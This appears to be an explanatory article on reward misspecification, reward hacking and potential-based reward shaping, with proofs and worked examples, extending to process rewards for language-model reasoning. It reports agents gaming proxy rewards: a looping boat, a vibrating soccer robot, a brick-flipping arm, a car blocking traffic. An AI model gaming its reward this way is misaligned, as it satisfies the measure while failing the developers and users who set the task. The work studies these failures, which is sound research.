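# Reward misspecification and reward hacking under dense reward shaping, and inverse reward design

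## Rewards, shaping and the gap between a written reward and the result wanted

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the *reward*, and it changes its behaviour to increase the total. A designer has to decide how to compute the reward. If the designer rewards only the finished task, the agent may need a very long time to finish it even once. Rewards for intermediate progress can shorten that time, but they can also produce an agent that keeps collecting them and never finishes the task.

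A robot is in a corridor with four positions and a goal just beyond the last. It loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for the move into the goal. To encourage the robot to reach the goal faster, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards it, except the move into the goal. Each of these forward moves now earns a net 2 points, while a backward move still loses 1. The numbers come from Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which use a bicycle instead of a robot.

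A robot that walks straight to the goal from the far end of the corridor collects 106 points, 2 for each of three forward moves and 100 for reaching the goal. But a robot that steps forward and then back gains 1 point and ends up where it started, so it can repeat the two moves. If it does this 100 times before walking to the goal, it collects 206 points. With no limit on time, the total can grow indefinitely, and a robot that reaches the goal could always have scored more by repeating the two moves again first. Under the original rule, without the bonus, each such pair of moves loses 2 points.

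### States, actions and returns

A *state* is the situation the agent is in (here, the robot's position), and an *action* is something it can do there. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, one run from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

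where $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. Chance may enter into the agent's choices or into their effects, so what the agent tries to maximise is the expected return, the average over all the ways an episode could go.

Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process. Besides the discount factor, it consists of the possible states $S$, the actions $A$ open to the agent, a reward function $R$, and a table of probabilities $T$ that shows how likely each action is to lead from one state to any other. "Markov" means that the probabilities in $T$ depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The condition also limits what a reward can depend on. A bonus for only the first visit to each position would stop the robot's shuttling, but the state would then have to include a record of the positions already visited as well as the current position.

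In the corridor, the discount factor determines whether the bonus does harm. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the straight walk has a return of about 103 and endless shuttling about 51, so the best policy still goes to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the returns are about 106 and 501, so shuttling is better than walking to the goal, a problem that a designer who tested the bonus only at $\gamma = 0.99$ would miss.

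### Why designers add rewards

If a task requires twenty correct choices in a row, each between two options, and gives a reward only at the end, an untrained agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt has a return of zero, so those attempts give the agent no basis for preferring one action to another. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the general point that when rewards are *sparse*, meaning that they come rarely and typically only on success or failure, a uniformly random policy will probably have a return of zero for every state and action it visits.

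Learning is still hard after the robot first reaches the goal. Suppose it gets there by chance after forty moves, eighteen of them backwards. It receives one reward for the whole episode, and a simple learning rule gives all forty moves the same credit. The robot can learn that the backward moves contributed nothing only by comparing many episodes. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is called *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as episodes get longer.

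*Reward shaping* helps with both difficulties. The designer keeps the task's own reward $R$ and adds a second function $F$, so that the agent trains on

$$R' = R + F$$

while the designer still judges the result by $R$. Since $F$ can take a value at every step, the combined reward can be *dense*: the agent gets some signal at many or all steps, long before its first success. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the added term as domain knowledge that aids credit assignment, which is a fair description and also shows where errors can enter. In $F$ the designer writes down a belief about what counts as progress, for instance that capturing a piece helps to win a game of chess. Such a belief may hold in most states and fail in a few.

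A shaping reward can be bad even when the belief behind it is true. Moving forward in the corridor really was progress, but the agent should not have been rewarded for it again after every retreat. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. A potential-based reward equals $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi(s)$ is the "potential" of the current state and $\Phi(s')$ is that of the next.

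Another way to cope with sparse rewards is to give the agent ready-made sequences of actions, called options. If the twenty choices are grouped into four blocks, an agent choosing at random between two blocks each time succeeds on average once in sixteen attempts, with no change to the reward. But the designer still has to know which blocks to supply. Shaping requires less knowledge, since a rough measure of progress is often easy to write down.

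### A wrong reward, an exploited reward and an untrained agent

A robot that never reaches its goal may have a bad reward or may not have learned enough, and the two faults need opposite repairs. Telling them apart requires two reward functions. The *true reward* would rank behaviour as the designer wants it ranked. The *proxy reward* is the function that the designer writes or trains and that the agent receives. In the corridor, the original rule can stand for the true reward, and the rule with the bonus is the proxy.

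*Reward misspecification* is a difference between the proxy reward and the true reward that can change which behaviour is best. Doubling every reward is not misspecification, because it leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define misspecification as the proxy's failure to preserve the true objective's ordering. Under both definitions, misspecification is a property of the written reward and exists before any agent acts.

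Sparse rewards can also be misspecified. Suppose an agent in a maze earns 1 for getting out and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Its return is the same whether it leaves after ten moves or ten thousand, so the reward is misspecified if the designer wanted a quick exit.

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while failing or lowering the true one. The shuttling robot is a case of it. The word suggests cunning, but trial and error is enough: the robot steps back once by accident, steps forward again, and the total goes up. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test of whether a proxy leaves room for such behaviour. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

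$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, some change of policy would look like an improvement under the proxy and be a loss under the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" uses a cleaning robot to show that a proxy that omits part of the true reward is hackable in some cases but not others. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the proxy and true reward are an unhackable pair, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other two rooms, the pair is hackable. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the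 attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

An unhackable proxy can still leave part of the task undone. Under the first proxy, a robot can leave the kitchen dirty and still get a perfect score, even though it never raised its proxy reward at the expense of the true reward.

Reward hacking differs from a failure to learn. A robot that wanders the corridor because it has never found the goal may do badly under both the proxy and the true reward, and more training or better exploration may well fix the problem. The same changes make a hacking robot worse, because it becomes more efficient at shuttling. Where both returns can be measured, a hacking agent's proxy return rises while its true return stalls or falls, whereas the proxy return stays low if the agent has failed to learn.

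Often nobody can measure both the written reward and the result wanted, so the trained agent's behaviour is ambiguous evidence about the reward. *Quantifying Differences In Reward Functions* (2020) raises this objection to judging a learned reward by the policy trained on it. A bad policy may mean that the reward fails to reflect what people want, or that the optimisation failed. A good policy is evidence about the reward only in the test environment, because the same reward may encourage very different behaviour in a slightly different one.

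Poor learning can also hide a bad reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies, and that better optimisation then tends to bring sudden qualitative changes in behaviour. A corridor robot that learned too poorly to discover shuttling back and forth would reach the goal, making the bonus look sound when it wasn't.

Researchers use these terms more loosely. Wang and colleagues list reward gaming, reward overoptimization, specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. Reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the sensor or memory that produces the reward, is a special case of reward hacking. Goal misgeneralization fits less well, because an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correctly specified reward.

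### A language model's reasoning as the same kind of problem

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic, since the next state is the current text with the new token added to the end. The policy is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. The action can equally be defined as a reasoning step made up of several tokens, such as a line of a calculation.

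What remains is to say when the reward comes. An *outcome reward* is zero until the last token and then scores the final answer only. It is as sparse as a reward can be. When a rule computes it, such as a match with the known answer, it is a *verifiable reward*. A *process reward* comes at the end of each reasoning step, usually from a process reward model, a second model whose training equips it to score steps. For a solution with $K$ steps, Pan and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

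$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\right],$$

where $R_k$ is the score of step $k$ in the light of the prompt and the text up to that point. Nobody fixes $K$ in advance, because the model's own output determines it. As in the corridor, then, the total depends on how many rewarded steps there are as well as on whether they lead anywhere.

A model has to find the price of three shirts at 12 dollars each, with a quarter off. A correct solution has three lines, $3 \times 12 = 36$, $36 / 4 = 9$ and $36 - 9 = 27$. If the model writes 8 on the second line and answers 28, an outcome reward gives zero to the whole text, including the correct first line. A process reward can credit the first line and mark down the second, which is the help with credit assignment that shaping offers.

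The third line, $36 - 8 = 28$, has correct arithmetic but a useless result, so whoever builds the scorer has to decide whether it deserves credit. An outcome reward avoids that decision, but it gives full marks if two mistakes happen to cancel and the text ends in 27. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a flawed proxy may score a valid proof and a fabricated argument alike. A process reward is partly an attempt to close this gap in outcome rewards, but it introduces another proxy.

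A process reward can be added to an outcome reward, in which case it is shaping in the sense of $R + F$. It can also replace the outcome reward, and then the objective reflects the final answer only to the extent that the step scores happen to track it.

The comparison with the robot has limits. A language model has already learned from a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins, and its first attempts at a problem often include some correct answers. A sparse reward is therefore much more useful to it than to a robot that moves at random. But the corridor has only seven possible moves, and a designer could check the reward for every one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ different texts of ten tokens. A scorer's training can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so its scores for texts far from that training are extrapolations. Pan and colleagues note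 that as reinforcement learning changes the policy, the model produces text further and further from what the scorer's training covered.

### Kinds of evidence

A proof can establish whether a form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every process that meets the proof's assumptions. It doesn't establish how a real agent will behave before it reaches the best policy, or whether the original reward was right. In simulated robots and games, researchers can write down both the proxy and a stand-in for the true reward, then measure hacking as the gap between the agent's scores on the two. But these environments are small, and researchers often build in the flaw on purpose, so such work is better at showing that a failure is possible than how common it is.

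Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, which requires an assumption about how designers choose rewards. A simulation cannot test that assumption if the simulated designer is built to follow it, so testing it requires observing people as they write rewards.

Training experiments on language models provide the most direct evidence about process rewards. Nobody can write down the true reward for good reasoning, so researchers generally measure accuracy on problems with known answers. If step scores rise while accuracy falls, that is strong evidence of hacking. If both rise, the reasoning may still be unsound, because accuracy measures only the answers. Developers also publish accounts of their own training runs, at a scale few outsiders could reproduce. But they choose what to publish, and unless they also ran the comparison without the process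 reward, readers cannot separate its effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the run.

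## What is proved about adding rewards to speed learning

The corridor bonus is harmful because the robot can earn it again after every retreat. Klassen fixes this by giving each position a number (0, 3, 6 and 9 along the corridor, and 9 again at the goal) and adding the change in that number to the reward for each move. A forward move still earns 3 extra points, but a backward move now loses 3. Stepping forward and back therefore loses 2 points in total, as it did without the bonus.

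These numbers are potentials. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward never changes which policies are optimal, whatever function $\Phi$ the designer picks and however the environment responds to the agent's actions. They also proved a converse. If a shaping reward doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which adding it can make a worse policy come out best.

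*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) relates this kind of shaping to potentials in physics. Height is a familiar example, because a walker who returns to the starting point has gained no height overall, however long the route.

### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The shaping rewards, discounted and added up, come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

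The potential of every state in between appears twice with the same weight, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Only the two ends survive. In an episode that never ends, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In one that does end, the designer has to make that term zero by giving the final state a potential of zero. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the agent has no influence over where it starts. So for every policy $\pi$,

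$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)],$$

where $J'$ is the expected return with shaping and $J$ the expected return without it.

Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of policies and the differences between their returns. This is a stronger result than the theorem. As Klassen notes, it means that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

In a shorter corridor, the robot starts two steps from a goal with a reward of 5, the discount factor is 0.99, and the designer adds a reward of 1 for each step closer. Going straight to the goal gives a return of $1 + 0.99 \times (1+5) = 6.94$. Stepping forward and back forever gives $1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = 50.25$, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

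If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, it is −2 at the start, −1 halfway and 0 at the goal. The first step forward then earns $0.99 \times (-1) + 2 = 1.01$, a step back earns $0.99 \times (-2) + 1 = -0.98$, and the last step earns 1 in addition to the goal's reward of 5.

| Policy | No shaping | 1 per step closer | Potential: minus distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 4.95 | 6.94 | 6.95 |
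| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 50.25 | 2.00 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

With the potential, going straight is again 4.95 better than looping. The loop still earns about 0.04 each time round, but this gives the robot no reason to shuttle, because standing still earns 0.02 per step and any robot that never reaches the goal ends with the same total of 2.00.

Changing the size of a plain bonus can change which route is best, but scaling the potentials does not. If the designer multiplies the potentials by ten, looping returns 20.00 and going straight returns 24.95, so the gap is still 4.95. With a plain bonus of 0.10 per step, going straight is still best, by 5.15 to 5.03, but with a bonus of 0.11, looping is best, by 5.53 to 5.17. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares ways of shaping rewards for a humanoid robot, similarly reports that potential-based terms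 were significantly more robust to scaling.

### Why any other bonus fails somewhere

The converse means that for every bonus that isn't potential-based, someone could construct an environment where it does damage. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular environment, as the bonus of 0.10 is in this corridor.

The construction needs only three states. From state $A$ the agent can go to the end state $E$ directly, or it can go through $B$. The detour collects more shaping reward than the direct route by

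$$\Delta = F(A,B) + \gamma F(B,E) - F(A,E).$$

If $\Delta$ is zero for every choice of $A$ and $B$, then $F$ is potential-based, because setting $\Phi(s) = -F(s,E)$ gives back exactly the formula in the theorem. So a shaping reward that is not potential-based must have some pair of states for which $\Delta$ isn't zero. Say it is positive. Let the original reward pay $\Delta/2$ for the direct route and nothing for the detour. The direct route is then better by $\Delta/2$, but once the shaping reward is added the detour leads by $\Delta/2$. If $\Delta$ is negative, the same trick works with the two routes exchanged. (A shaping reward that also depends on the action is easier still to catch out, since it can favour one of two actions that lead to the same place.)

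If a robot got a bonus of 1 point for each step closer to the goal, it would collect 1 point by jumping straight there and 1.99 by taking two steps. It would take the two steps even if the original reward were 0.495 higher for the jump.

The argument relies on being free to invent both the transitions and the original reward. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* call it a partial converse because it assumes complete transition dynamics. They trace the positive half of the theorem to Porteus in 1975. A designer who knows the environment well can sometimes use another bonus safely after checking it in that environment. Such checks are easy to get wrong. A simulated bicycle, for example, rode in circles when its designers rewarded it for heading towards the goal.

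### Conditions that are easy to break

The $\gamma$ in the shaping reward must be the agent's discount factor. If the designer of the two-step corridor omits it and uses only the change in potential, $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, shuttling returns 0.50 and standing still returns 0, although the two have equal returns under the original reward. When there is no discounting, Klassen also requires that every policy eventually reach an end state.

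The potential of the final state has to be zero, or shaping can change which policy is optimal. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, entering the first yields $1000\gamma$ and entering the second yields $100 + 10\gamma$, so for any discount factor above 10/99 the agent prefers the goal with no reward. This happens because the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains in the total and depends on where the agent finishes. Cancelling the shaping reward on the final move, as was suggested earlier, doesn't help because the total then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state.

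This applies to any state where an episode ends, even if it ends only because the robot runs out of time. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it and have a potential of zero in episodes that end there.

Setting the final potential to zero can produce odd-looking rewards. If the potential in the two-step corridor is 0 at the start and 1 halfway, the last step into the goal gets a shaping reward of −1. The total is still right, at $0.99 + 0.99 \times (5-1) = 4.95$, but a large enough potential could make the reward for the successful move negative. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) guards against this by capping the potential at 0.9 when the goal reward is 1.

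Potentials may change while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, write the shaping reward as $\gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$, where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent arrived in each state. The sum of the shaping rewards still telescopes, because the amount subtracted on leaving a state is the amount added on entering it. If a designer updated the potential in between and subtracted the new value, the difference would stay in the total. Some earlier researchers had thought that the potentials must converge before the agent can. Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not require the potentials to converge, and they illustrated it with random potentials that never did.

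### A potential is a first guess

Wiewiora (2003) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to changing the initial estimates in Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, each the return expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the proof, one learner receives the shaping reward, and a second receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to all its estimates for state $s$. Given the same experiences, the two make identical corrections to their tables, so their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so the two learners behave alike throughout if they choose by comparing actions, as nearly all do.

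Shaping with a fixed potential in effect tells the agent in advance how good each state is. The ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state. Klassen points out that this choice makes every optimal value under shaping zero, which is easy to learn. His slides show how a designer might approximate it in a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and goes in a random direction otherwise. A reasonable potential there is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

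Wiewiora warns that if the initial estimates are below the true values, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. With optimistic estimates, the time is only polynomial, at least in deterministic environments. Devlin and Kudenko show that shaping is no longer equivalent to setting initial estimates when the potential changes during learning, because estimates set at the start cannot account for later changes.

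### Potentials for language models

For a language model, a potential is a score for an unfinished text. The natural choice is an estimate of how well the model will do from that point. This estimate depends on the model's policy, which changes during training, so it isn't obvious that the theorem covers it.

In *Length Value Model*, for example, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate, after every token, how much more text is to come. Each token carries a small fixed penalty, so the discounted total of the remaining penalties lies between −1 and 0 and rises to 0 at the end of the text. The training texts come from one fixed version of the language model, so the estimates reflect how long that version's texts tend to be. Zhang and colleagues propose using the estimates as a shaping potential but leave reinforcement learning with them to future work.

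As the language model changes, the estimates match its behavior less closely. The guarantee still holds, because a frozen estimate is a function of the text and any function of the text can serve as a potential, but an outdated estimate gives poorer guidance. If the designer keeps updating the estimate, Devlin and Kudenko's condition requires that the score added on reaching a piece of text be the same score subtracted on moving past it. Müller and Kudenko face this problem in robotics, where the potential comes from a model that compares images and improves during training. They recompute the shaping rewards of all stored experience after each update. They also argue that errors in the model's comparisons will slow learning without changing the optimum, so they can use a small and fairly inaccurate model.

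The cancellation also limits what a potential can achieve. With matching discount factors, the length estimates would add the same total to short and long answers, because it depends only on the prompt. The estimates could help the model learn which words lead to long answers, but could not make it prefer short ones. The Delta mechanism, which trains language models on differences between successive step scores, relies on the same kind of cancellation.

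This guarantee does not cover rewards for particular actions. Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, study a controller that decides whether a language model should next retrieve information, draft, check, revise or submit. They prove the theorem for this setting, with potentials that may vary by step but must be zero at the last step. They also prove that a bonus for an action can change the best policy. For instance, a bonus for checking may favour unnecessary checks. They used no intermediate rewards and trained the controller on the quality of the finished work.

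A process reward can be harmless in a given task without being potential-based. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) state the exact requirement in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*: after every possible history, each action that maximizes the total process reward from that point on must also be among the best for the outcome. A step can therefore have a high score of its own and still be a bad choice. The requirement covers every maximizing action because, if a good and a bad action tie, the model may settle on either. This nearly restates the aim, and checking it requires knowing the best action after every history. Wu and colleagues could check it in a small artificial task because they could compute the optimal policy exactly. In practice, the requirement is more useful as a warning about scores based only on the latest step, which can ignore earlier evidence that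 bears on what to do next.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but a real agent stops training before it reaches the best one. Suppose the designer of the two-step corridor mistakenly uses the distance to the goal, rather than its negative, as the potential, so that it is 2 at the start and 1 halfway. Going straight is still 4.95 better than never arriving. But the first step forward now earns −1.01 and standing still earns −0.02, so a robot that has not yet discovered the goal learns to stay put, and the guarantee doesn't help if training ends there.

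Even a sensible potential may not save much time. Ng, Harada and Russell reported substantial reductions in learning time, but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal benefits in speed for its humanoid. Devlin and Kudenko note that when several agents learn together, shaping can even change the policies they end up with, because there may be more than one stable outcome and shaping affects which one they find.

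A more basic limit is that potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking, including any mistakes in it. In the shirt-price problem, an outcome reward rates a solution with two cancelling errors as highly as a sound one. If the designer adds a potential-based process reward to separate them, the two solutions remain tied in the total. To break the tie, the designer needs a reward that changes the ranking, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that the rest of the ranking is preserved.

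### How much can a proxy differ and still be safe?

An unhackable proxy, as Skalse and colleagues define it, never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies, though it may treat as equal two policies that the true reward distinguishes. They show that when the agent can vary its policy continuously, no useful unhackable proxy ranks policies differently from the true reward.

The result assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. A reward is *trivial* on a set of policies if all of them get the same return, and two rewards are *equivalent* on the set if they rank its policies identically. If the set contains some policy and every policy obtained by slightly changing its action probabilities, then any two rewards that are non-trivial on the set and form an unhackable pair there are equivalent on it.

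The reason is geometric. A policy can be described by its *visit counts*, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts, and a policy's return is how far it lies in that direction. Unless two reward functions point in the same direction, some small change in visit counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. If the set of policies includes all small changes around a policy, it includes a change of this kind.

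In the cleaning robot example, the proxy that left out only the kitchen was unhackable when the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. The proxy and true reward become a hackable pair once the robot can choose the probability of cleaning each room. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 on both rewards, while cleaning the kitchen for certain scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

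Considering only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones doesn't help, because both sets still allow small changes to a policy.

For a finite set of policies, however, such as all the deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues state that every reward has a non-trivial one that is unhackable against it but not equivalent, provided at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. For example, the visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, and a second reward can only rank the two policies the same way as the first, the opposite way or equally, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial. The same paper derives the result for continuously varying policies differently, as a special case of a theorem that also covers errors in an agent's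 model of its environment.

Even in a finite set, such proxies can be fragile. Suppose three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts each as 1. The proxy then never prefers a less valuable set of rooms to a more valuable one. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, to the kitchen alone. Skalse and colleagues also examine *simplifications*, proxies that turn some of the true reward's preferences into ties and keep all its existing ties. A process with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. For one ranking of these policies, such a proxy can make the bottom two tie but not the middle two. Making three tie always makes the reward trivial.

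A language model's probabilities vary continuously during training, so its situation resembles the first result more than the second. A process reward can be hackable without ever being hacked, because hackable means only that a damaging pair of policies exists, and training may never go from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy that does very well on the true reward and badly on the proxy, even if no agent would ever find that policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

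Laidlaw and colleagues use a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents alongside the strict one. Given a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. A proxy can therefore misrank many policies and still be acceptable. This definition is closer to what a developer wants to know, but whether a proxy is hackable then depends on the task and the reference policy.

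### When the true reward is not the best one to train on

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis, Barto and colleagues, 2010) separates the designer's objective, which evaluates the agent's whole history, from the reward that the agent learns from. The *optimal reward* is the one that leads a given agent, with its own learning method and a limited lifetime, to do best on the designer's objective, averaged over the environments it may face. A limited agent can sometimes do better on the objective by learning from a different reward, although an unlimited agent could not.

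The two-step corridor contains a simple example. Suppose a robot can look only one move ahead. With the original reward, every move from the start looks worthless, so the robot may never leave. With the plain bonus of 1 per step closer, it steps forward for the bonus, sees the goal and moves to it. The same bonus traps a robot that looks further ahead, so a reward can suit one agent and fail a more capable one. This is a problem for anyone who keeps a reward fixed while the agent improves. The example isn't a reason to give up the guarantee, because using minus the distance as a potential would also have worked here. Finding the optimal reward also requires a way to measure the designer's objective, and nobody has a complete measure of good reasoning in a language model.

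*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) proves that an agent can learn from less experience if the designer supplies a rough estimate of each state's value that is within a known factor of the true optimal value. The paper modifies an algorithm that explores by adding a bonus for rarely visited states and reduces the bonus as visits accumulate. The modified version also uses the designer's estimate to decide where exploration is worthwhile, so the agent can rule out unpromising parts of the environment early. The saving grows with the share of the environment that the estimate rules out, and is small when most states look about equally promising.

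The proof supports shaping whose influence fades. The estimate guides the early search, and as the exploration bonuses shrink, the agent comes to depend on the task's own reward. The proof does not support a process reward that keeps its full weight throughout training, even if its early guidance is just as good.

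## Simulated robots and games trained on shaped rewards

Any bonus that isn't potential-based fails in some environment. The proof uses a three-state environment built for that purpose, but researchers in the 1990s ran into the same problem by accident when they rewarded simulated robots for things that usually accompany success.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. The agent could turn the handlebars or lean, and it learned to balance without shaping, from only a punishment for falling over. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), reports that agents fell about 500 times on average before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. The punishment was enough because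 an untrained agent falls almost at once, so every attempt soon gave it feedback. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres.

A distant goal gives a beginner no such information, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards it. In their first experiments they did not punish riding away, and the bicycle circled near the start at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Part of each circle earned reward and the rest was not penalised. They also attributed the circling to the fact that circles of a certain size are physically very stable on a bicycle. Ng, Harada and Russell, in retelling the result, describe the circles as tiny and mention only the missing penalty.

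Ng, Harada and Russell also describe a soccer robot that David Andre and Astro Teller were training. Possession matters in soccer, so Andre and Teller rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The 1999 paper cites a personal communication for this story, so there is no earlier published experiment to check it against.

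In the best-known case, the researchers used a game's own score as the reward instead of writing one. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI (2016), describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the score in *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. The targets worked as dense rewards for progress only while a player kept moving along the course.

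Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one toy brick on another. One of their rewards depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. When a brick lies upside down on the table, its original bottom face is one brick's height up, about where it would be if the brick were stacked on another, so the height measurement did not distinguish flipping from stacking. Unlike in the other three cases, the arm did not have to repeat anything.

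### When a more capable agent does worse

These faults were all accidental. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately misspecified rewards and varied the agent. They used four environments: a traffic simulator, a model of government policy in the COVID-19 pandemic, a simulated patient whose blood glucose the agent controls with insulin, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each environment, they wrote a true reward and one or more proxies, for a total of nine proxies.

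The proxies went wrong in three ways. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for example by penalising harsh acceleration too lightly. Others replaced a consideration with a different measure of roughly the same thing, such as average speed instead of average journey time. The rest measured the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. Most of these proxies replace the true reward rather than adding to it, so they are misspecified dense rewards but not shaping in the strict sense.

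Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt then made the agents more capable by enlarging their neural networks, training them longer, or giving them finer control over their actions or more accurate observations. More capable agents generally got higher proxy rewards. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell, and in four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly as it fell.

The traffic simulator gives the clearest example. The agent controls some of the cars where a side road joins a highway. The true reward depends on average journey time, and the proxy is average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly. Beyond a certain size, the network learned to stop its car on the side road and block the traffic behind it, which kept the highway clear. If ten cars all merge and travel at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If one waits while the other nine travel at 30,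 the average is 27, but the waiting car never arrives.

A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen both rewards rise together and had no reason to expect the change. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt therefore also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Their detectors worked in some environments but performed poorly in others.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt changed one thing at a time, so they could link each fall in true reward to a cause. But they chose the nine faults themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice.

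In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) reused the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations. Training on the proxy alone again produced policies with a worse true return than the reference policy. The researchers prevented much of the damage by penalising policies for visiting states and actions at very different rates from the reference policy. A more capable optimiser is therefore less dangerous if it has to stay near behaviour people already trust, though it also has less room to improve on that behaviour.

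### Language models in gridworlds

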